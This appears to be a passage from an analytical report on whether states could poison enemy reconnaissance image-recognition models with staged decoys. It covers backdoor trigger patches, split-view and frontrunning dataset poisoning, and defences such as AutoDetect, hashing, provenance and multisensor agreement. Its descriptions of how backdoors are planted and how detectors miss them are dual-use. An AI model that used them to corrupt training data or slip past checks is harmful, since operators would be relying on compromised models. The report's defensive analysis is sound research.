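An attack that works only some of the time is also less useful against video than against still images. Zhang and colleagues at RAND calculate that even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, the model would still identify a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. By comparison, TNO's backdoor worked in at most 52% of test pictures.

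The RAND team also simulated metal reflectors, which show up as bright spots in radar images. Reflectors placed on vehicles cut a detector's average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images of vehicles with reflectors brought it back to 56%. An army that displays a disguise in peacetime may give its enemy the images it needs for such retraining.

Combining sensors raises the deceiver's costs further. A printed patch doesn't work against radar or radio receivers, so a scene that has to fool those as well as cameras needs suitable metal and emissions in addition to paint. Sometimes a decoy can do without the emissions. Modern War Institute notes that Ukraine's real Patriot units transmit as little as possible, which makes a silent decoy more believable.

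Strom compared the effort needed for poisoning and evasion in 10,000 simulated trials. Each trial had two clusters of points and a simple classifier that drew a straight line between them. To get one chosen point misclassified, an attacker could either move that point across the line or alter one training point so that the line moved. Altering the training point took a change 165 times as large on average and made the classifier less accurate overall. Strom's attacker could alter only one training point, and two-dimensional clusters are very different from satellite pictures, so the ratio can't be applied precisely to a real detector. In further tests, an attacker who knew only the general distribution of the training data did considerably worse than one who had the data itself. A state staging scenes for an enemy archive would be unlikely to know even the distribution.

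### Crews, equipment and exposure

A web server can return a poisoned picture to every visitor without further work, but a decoy needs people to tend it. Ukrainian crews stay near their fake Patriots to move the launchers and radar, because a battery that never changes would look abandoned. They also tend the decoys after a strike, which makes the Russians more confident that they hit something real. Ihnat describes dummies as combat units with their own soldiers. Ukrainian units build some decoys from broken equipment, but an army that stages scenes with working vehicles can't use them elsewhere while it does so.

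Deception on this scale also needs permission. According to Modern War Institute, a US Patriot battery wanting to use decoys would typically need approval from a division or corps commander. A programme to influence an enemy's future training data would have to compete with the army's immediate needs for the same crews and lorries, and would bring no benefit until the enemy retrained its models.

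An ordinary decoy can succeed even if the enemy later identifies it. Modern War Institute argues that by then the enemy has already wasted a missile or the real unit has moved. When the decoy is meant to corrupt a training set, late discovery may be as bad for the deceiver as early discovery. If a close-up of the wreckage shows wooden missiles, an analyst can correct the label on every earlier picture before an engineer trains on them.

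The enemy may even capture the decoy itself. After Ukrainian troops withdrew from Avdiivka in early 2024, Russian military bloggers said Russian forces had captured a fake Sentinel radar, according to Euromaidan Press. An attacker whose web domain is exposed can buy another for perhaps $15, but the enemy learns from a captured decoy how a whole series was built. TNO's detector flags suspicious pictures without deleting them because even a failed attack can be informative.

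### Deceivers rarely learn whether it worked

A reconnaissance satellite leaves no record on the ground comparable to a web server's request log. A deceiver may know that a satellite passed overhead, but not whether it took a picture or what happened to the picture afterwards.

People who build ordinary decoys get much better information. Soldiers bring Metinvest the wreckage after each hit, a company spokesman explains in ABC 17 News' *True to life but without the price tag*, and the designers change any design that survives too long at the front. A missile strike is good evidence that someone took the decoy for a real weapon, but it destroys the decoy and doesn't show that anyone later used pictures of it for training.

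Russian announcements provide another kind of feedback. A Modern War Institute article reports that Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and up to five more later that year, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and still had some in service. The article treats this as a sign that the decoys work. It may be, but officials also exaggerate, and they may have counted single launchers or radars as whole systems.

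In 1995 the American ambassador showed Indian officials satellite pictures from which they learned exactly what the United States had seen and how it had interpreted it. India used this knowledge three years later. Governments rarely learn this much about an opponent's collection, and an enemy is unlikely to reveal as much about its training data.

Without feedback, a deceiver can't easily improve an attack. In the TNO trial, success varied unpredictably with the size of the square, the poison rate and the detector. The researchers concluded that finding a good combination takes trial and error, which a real attacker presumably couldn't carry out unnoticed. A state that thought it had planted a backdoor could test it by showing the trigger to the enemy's sensors, but it would have to guess the result from the enemy's behaviour, and the test would give the enemy another picture of the trigger.

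## Which findings about defender detection carry over to military collection

A state that stages scenes for enemy sensors may never learn that the enemy has recognised its decoys. Whether the enemy recognises them depends partly on how well defences developed for web data work on reconnaissance images. Most of those defences work by detecting changes to a file, a web page or the pixels of a picture, and a genuine photograph of a dummy tank has no such changes.

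### What a hash can show

When a dataset's URL list includes a hash of each image, a mismatch shows that the image at that URL has changed. An intelligence agency can protect its archive the same way, by hashing each satellite image on arrival and checking it again before training. But this check can't detect a decoy such as a plywood howitzer, because the hash will still match as long as the file hasn't changed since it arrived.

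The hash check protects the archive from someone who breaks into the network and edits stored images, but not from an insider who alters an image before the agency hashes it. It covers labels only if the agency hashes them too.

### The 2025 guidance on public datasets

Armed forces and their contractors also use public datasets, where hashes can detect the kind of change they were designed to detect. The main official advice is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued in May 2025 with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, owners of US national security systems, civilian federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

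The NSA guidance on split-view poisoning warns that an attacker can often buy enough control of a dataset to poison it for about $1,000, and sometimes for $60. It recommends that dataset makers publish a hash of every item, periodically download the data again and review anything that has changed. It also recommends that users check the hashes as they download and discard any item that fails. This advice is sound, but a strict check of Conceptual Captions 3M would have discarded more than half of the images still online.

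The guidance repeats the two defences against frontrunning poisoning that Carlini and colleagues proposed, random copying order and delayed release. It also tells users to train only on snapshots that a trusted party has verified. It says attackers could poison "as much as 6.5%" of Wikipedia, although Carlini and colleagues calculated 6.5% as a cautious minimum. Like them, it acknowledges that subtle edits may get past both defences.

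The advice on general web crawls is stricter. An organisation that lacks the resources to check such data properly should not use it until better ways of establishing trust exist. An organisation that takes a finished model from another company should ask the developer to certify that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised, though this would do little to protect against undiscovered poison.

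The guidance suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers a small amount of poison and the model "forgets" the poison. This may work against general degradation or an attack like Nightshade. But in later experiments, Souly and colleagues found that diluting the poison made little difference to a backdoor, and Clarke and colleagues found cases in which closely matching clean data made a backdoor appear.

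The most useful advice for an agency's own reconnaissance images concerns provenance. The NSA guidance recommends a signed record of where each item came from and what happened to it afterwards, which people can add to but not rewrite. This record can't show whether a tank in an image is real. The guidance says similarly that content credentials, which are signed details attached to a media file, don't establish whether the content is "true". But if troops later capture a decoy, the agency could use the record to find every image of the sites where it stood, correct the labels and retrain the affected models. The guidance doesn't discuss this use, and there is no published test of it.

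### Looking at the same place again

Holding back a Wikipedia snapshot works because volunteers remove false edits in the meantime. Nobody removes a dummy tank from an enemy's field, so waiting helps only if the crew makes a mistake or other evidence turns up. Suppose each satellite pass has a chance q of catching such a mistake. If the passes are independent, the chance of exposing the decoy within k passes is

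P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 5%, this gives 64% after 20 passes and over 99% after 100. The true figures are probably lower because the passes are not independent. A decoy that looks right on one pass will probably look right on the next, and a careful crew may never make a visible mistake.

According to Pierson, software already performs two tasks well on overhead imagery. Change detection compares a new image with a baseline and marks the differences, and persistent monitoring follows a vehicle or ship over time. Either might expose a decoy launcher because it never moves, or because it leaves no tracks in soft ground when it does. However, Pierson presents both as ways to find real activity, and no published study seems to measure how many decoys they expose.

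An engineer can wait more easily than a commander, who may have only minutes to decide whether to fire at a launcher. The engineer can leave the launcher's picture out of the training set for a year, but the model then lags behind the enemy's equipment. Pierson warns that models trained on unchanging datasets can quickly become obsolete.

A military observer can also provoke a reaction, which a web crawler can't do. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes an incident near Pokrovsk in January 2025, when Maurin's unit didn't know whether Ukrainian or Russian soldiers held a trench. Maurin radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers leaving a bunker to search it, apparently with a prisoner.

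An army could test a suspected decoy in a similar way, for example by flying a drone towards a missile battery to see whether it responds. A lack of response would not prove that the battery is a decoy, because a real one with orders to stay silent would also do nothing. In peacetime, when much of the training data would be collected, such a test could also cause a diplomatic incident or worse. Maurin's episode shows only that provocation can reveal where soldiers are, so the case for using it against decoys relies on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

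### Agreement among sensors

The military counterpart of trusting only what appears on many websites is to require several kinds of sensor to agree. This is a weaker test in one respect, because all the sensors observe the same object. One decoy with the right shape, metal and heat may fool all of them. Requiring agreement therefore makes a convincing decoy more expensive to build, but not impossible.

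*Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how far agreement among sensors improves the detection of hidden vehicles. The researchers mounted three main cameras on a drone. One recorded heat. Another recorded 25 narrow bands of red and near-infrared light, which can distinguish materials that look alike to the eye. The third recorded polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate, which can reveal the smooth surfaces and edges of manufactured objects.

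The researchers collected 3,726 sets of matching images and trained a separate detector for each camera. Their system accepts a vehicle if at least two detectors report the same type in the same place, or if one detector reports it with confidence above 0.75. The table compares this rule with each camera's detector alone and with one detector that received all the images stacked together. Mean average precision (mAP) is an overall accuracy score from 0 to 1.

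| Input | mAP | Vehicles found | Detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared | 0.731 | 52.2% | 87.3% |
| Spectral bands | 0.757 | 58.6% | 92.3% |
| Polarisation | 0.772 | 61.6% | 91.7% |
| All three, stacked | 0.783 | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| All three, by agreement | 0.827 | 70.4% | 89.9% |

Agreement between sensors helped the system find more vehicles, but it still missed three in ten, and a slightly higher share of its detections were wrong than with the spectral or polarisation camera alone. Individual sensors also failed in ways that depended on the material. The infrared detector missed one metal tank because metal emits little heat radiation for its temperature and mostly reflects its surroundings.

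This was a test of camouflage rather than decoys. It came close to testing decoys in one way, because the five types of vehicle included metal and plastic versions of a tank and of a missile vehicle. The detectors had to tell these versions apart to score well, but they had learned from labelled examples of both, and the overall score doesn't show how often they mistook one version for the other.

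An agency would also need to change the voting rule before using it to look for decoys. If one detector reports a metal tank and another reports a plastic tank at the same spot, the system normally discards both reports because they don't count as agreement. That disagreement may mean the object is fake, which makes it the most useful result for someone checking a training archive, so the system should show it to an analyst.

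Other sensing methods could help, although the evidence is less specific. According to *Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025), cameras that record light in fine spectral detail can identify materials by their "fingerprints", revealing objects that are disguised or made of something unexpected. Painted fabric and painted steel might therefore look different even in the same colour. This describes the technique's general capabilities and does not establish how often it identifies decoys.

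Radar engineers also have ways to recognise false echoes that an enemy transmits electronically. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) surveys these methods and their limits. One method works only with a particular radar and type of jamming, and its users have to set the threshold by hand. Another needs a strong, clear signal. A solid metal decoy is a different problem because its echo comes from a real object.

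Developers can measure how a recognition model handles unfamiliar objects, which radar engineers call confusers. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025) puts them in an extra class by applying a threshold to the strength of the model's features. An agency could use captured decoys as confusers and count how many the model rejects. Decoys that most closely copy the features of real equipment would be the hardest to reject.

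### Decoys that imitate heat and radar signatures

Decoy makers now try to deceive several sensors at once. According to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Telegraph, the Chinese company Gauss advertises inflatable weapons that imitate the heat and radio-frequency signatures of real ones. It also sells inflatable shelters that give off heat, so that an observer might think equipment is inside. Some sellers' inflatable aircraft cost a few hundred dollars. Militarnyi confirms that Russia has used some Chinese decoys, but the claims about their signatures come from the manufacturer.

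UNITED24 Media reports that engineers in Ukraine are considering similar features: smoke generators to imitate engine exhaust, and electronics that transmit false radio or radar signals.

Fiorenza (2023) reports in Janes that an inflatable Leopard 2A4 tank made by the Czech company Inflatech has a "granularity" of 0.2 metres for optical sensors, 0.6 metres for thermal sensors and 4 metres for electronic ones. These are probably the sizes of the smallest details the decoy imitates. If so, an optical satellite image at three metres per pixel would be far too coarse to expose it, but a drone camera that resolves a few centimetres or an imaging radar that resolves one metre might. This is an inference from the company's own figures, not the result of a test.

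The clearest recent failures involve a single sensor. Russia sends unarmed drones of foam or wood alongside armed Shahed drones. Maurin explains that the unarmed ones carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves strongly back toward their source, so their echo resembles a Shahed's. In ABC News' *Operation False Target*, the Ukrainian spokesman Ihnat says that a drone is "just a point on the radar", with a speed, direction and altitude, and that his forces can't identify it in flight. The JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, reports that Russian jamming and aerial decoys confused Ukraine's air defence radars during the invasion, and that Ukraine had to switch off and move many of them. But these radars track objects in the air, so these cases are weak evidence about satellites that take detailed images of the ground.

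Decoys can fool cameras as well. Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* describes a video released by Russia in which a drone homes in on a decoy of a Ukrainian M270 rocket launcher. *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* (Udinmwen, 2026) mentions a Russian strike that destroyed a fake Ukrainian F-16.

Such cases cannot be used to calculate a detection rate. A decoy that the enemy recognises and ignores usually leaves no video or announcement, so the public record consists mostly of decoys that worked. Even after a strike, it may be unclear what the target was. Kyiv Post reports that Moscow published a video of a missile hitting what it said were two Patriot launchers and a radar near the port of Yuzhne. Ukraine's air force commander replied that the targets were decoys. Each side had an obvious reason to give its version. If an engineer used that video for training,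 its label would depend on which side the analyst believed.

### How AutoDetect finds a patch

An object might also carry a visible trigger, such as a patterned square, and the defender could look for the trigger itself. TNO built a program for this, which gave *AutoDetect* its name. The program uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. TNO trained it on MS COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well but tends to rebuild strange patterns poorly.

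The program measures the difference between the original picture and the rebuilt one at every pixel. It then averages this error over small overlapping squares, which the researchers call slices. They used pictures of 320 by 320 pixels and slices of 25 by 25. To learn what errors are normal, the program collects the slice errors from a set of clean pictures and fits a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a new picture, it takes the largest slice error, e, and flags the picture if

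Φ((e − μ)/σ) > t

Here Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The researchers suggest a threshold t of at least 0.95.

They tested the program on sets in which every picture appeared twice, once clean and once with a 25-pixel patch in a random place. The table gives the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned picture gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. VOC2007 is another public photo collection, and the military vehicle set is the one TNO also used for its attack.

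| Method | Military vehicles | MS COCO | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.941 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| PAD | 0.902 | 0.633 | 0.725 |
| PaDIM | 0.538 | 0.637 | 0.555 |
| TRACE | not tested | 0.924 | 0.939 |

PAD looks for areas that seem unrelated to the rest of the picture and needs no clean examples. It did nearly as well as AutoDetect on military vehicles but much worse on the larger collections, and it was so slow that the researchers tested it on only part of them. TRACE examines how a trained detector responds to a picture, and its scores come from an earlier paper. PaDIM comes from factory inspection. Three other factory methods scored about 0.5 on MS COCO, no better than guessing, probably because ordinary photographs vary far more than products on an assembly line, which should all look the same.

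AutoDetect suits an agency with little data because it needed only 99 clean military pictures to set its normal range. Training the autoencoder on military pictures instead of public ones did not improve its results.

However, half the pictures in the test sets were poisoned, which makes detection look easier than it would be in a real archive. On VOC2007, the program classified 95% of pictures correctly. If it wrongly flags 5% of clean pictures and misses 5% of poisoned ones, then in an archive of 10,000 pictures with ten poisoned ones, it would flag about 500 clean pictures and nine or ten poisoned ones. An analyst would have to look at about 54 flagged pictures for each poisoned one found. That workload is manageable for an archive of this size but not for hundreds of millions of web images.

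### Small patches and real objects

AutoDetect works poorly on small patches. On MS COCO, its score with the standard slice size fell from 0.965 for a 25-pixel patch to 0.527 for a 15-pixel patch and 0.503 for a 10-pixel patch. Using 10-pixel slices raised the score for the 10-pixel patch only to 0.632. The researchers suggest that such small patches may be too weak to poison a model. But the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate in their attack on YOLOv10 at the 30% rate, though they doubt that the patches caused most of the errors.

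Patches would usually appear small in drone or satellite images. In the polarisation images that Wang and colleagues took, the largest type of vehicle covered about 1,500 pixels, roughly the area of a square 39 pixels wide. A painted patch a quarter of that width would be about ten pixels across. TNO's military pictures, by contrast, mostly show large vehicles photographed from the ground.

TNO's researchers also added their patches by computer, mixing 80% patch with 20% original picture. Unlike a square painted on a real truck, a digital patch doesn't share the scene's shadows, blur and perspective, and that mismatch may cause some of the reconstruction error. According to *AutoDetect*, nobody yet knows whether the method finds physical patches as well as digital ones, and the researchers call for datasets that include physical patches.

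A scene that contains only ordinary-looking objects has no patch to find. If a decoy looks like a tank, the autoencoder should rebuild it about as well as it rebuilds a real tank. Its reconstruction error measures how unusual a picture looks, not whether the objects in it are genuine, so the program may flag a real vehicle that is unfamiliar and pass a fake one that is familiar. Nobody has tested this, but it follows from how the method works, and the researchers expect the method to do badly against attacks that don't use patches.

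Like LightShed, other detectors depend on examples of the attack. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten took ten patches from earlier research, added them to 1,667 satellite images by computer and trained a detector to find them. The detector achieved a near-perfect F1 score of 0.999 on 1,029 test images. But those images contained the same ten patches, also added by computer, so the result doesn't show that the detector would find a different patch.

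A defender could collect examples of decoys in the same way, by photographing captured ones. Maurin, who founded a company that makes decoys, expects a new decoy signature to work best when the enemy first encounters it, because a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise a known fake. That would give the defender a growing advantage over a deceiver who keeps using one design. Maurin presents the effect on automated classifiers as a hypothesis, not something observed at the front.

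### Smaller archives, known custody and trained analysts

One advantage military archives have over web datasets is their smaller size. At 30 seconds a picture, one person could look through TNO's 1,456 military pictures in about 12 hours, while LAION-400M would take nearly 390 years without a break. A real military archive is much larger than TNO's collection, but a training set for one type of launcher may be small enough for people to check every picture.

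Agencies also have the advantage of custody, since they know which of their own satellites took an image and when, whereas a developer using web-scraped data often knows only a file's address. Custody makes it harder for an outsider to insert a false file, but it does not prevent an adversary from staging the scene that the satellite photographs. The advantage also shrinks as an agency uses more outside material. Pierson recommends making commercial imagery and publicly available information the first layer of analysis, with classified sources added for verification. Following this advice would give an agency more data to compare, but the agency would depend on other organisations' records of where the data came from.

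Trained analysts can judge whether a scene makes sense, which web filters don't do. For example, an analyst can ask why a missile battery has no fuel trucks. Pierson adds that analysts are personally responsible for judgments that may lead to military action, and that models used for targeting must perform well in tests across different sensors, conditions and times. Such testing could still miss a backdoor.

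Pierson writes that sensors now produce more imagery in a day than the whole Cold War system processed in a year, and that no workforce can keep up without help. Images chosen for training get more attention than most because someone has to label them. But if an agency saves time by having an existing model propose the labels, a person might only glance at a decoy that fools the model. There are no public figures on how often imagery analysts recognise decoys, so the claim that analysts would protect a training set is based on their skill rather than on a measured result.

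### Rare equipment, secrecy and patience

Anomaly detection needs a reliable baseline of what is normal, which is hardest to get for the equipment that matters most. *AutoDetect* describes a shortage of large, varied and representative military datasets, and its own 99 clean pictures came from a collection of common vehicles. For a hypothetical new enemy missile launcher, an agency might have only 20 pictures, all taken where the enemy chose to show it. If six of them show decoys, 30% of the reference set is false, and a program that looks for outliers may treat the decoys as a normal variant.

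Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check military collection for deception. They learned much of what they know about web poisoning from public data, but they cannot search a classified image archive for decoys. Results are hard to compare even in open military research. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) notes that research on recognising the intentions of military targets has no common public dataset, so each study uses its own.

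The classification rules that Pierson criticises for slowing retraining could also keep photographs of a captured decoy from the engineers whose model had learned from it. Secrecy hampers the deceiver too, because a state can't run an enemy's decoy detector on its own dummy tanks the way anyone can run the public Dolma filters on a web page before posting a comment there.

An opponent with time can make staged scenes look like ordinary change. The NSA guidance suggests that slow changes are more likely to be data drift, the natural change in data over time, while sudden and dramatic ones are more likely to be poisoning. This rule may be reasonable for attackers who want quick results, but a state could introduce a few decoys a year and repaint its vehicles in stages. Armies also modify their equipment gradually, so the staged changes would be mixed with genuine ones.

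India's preparations for its 1998 nuclear tests and the long-running Pravda network suggest that states are capable of this kind of patience, though neither involved staging scenes to influence an image recognition model. A long campaign also gives the defender more chances to capture a decoy or photograph its crew at work. No one has published an experiment comparing slow and fast poisoning on reconnaissance images, so we don't know whether slow poisoning would escape detection for longer.
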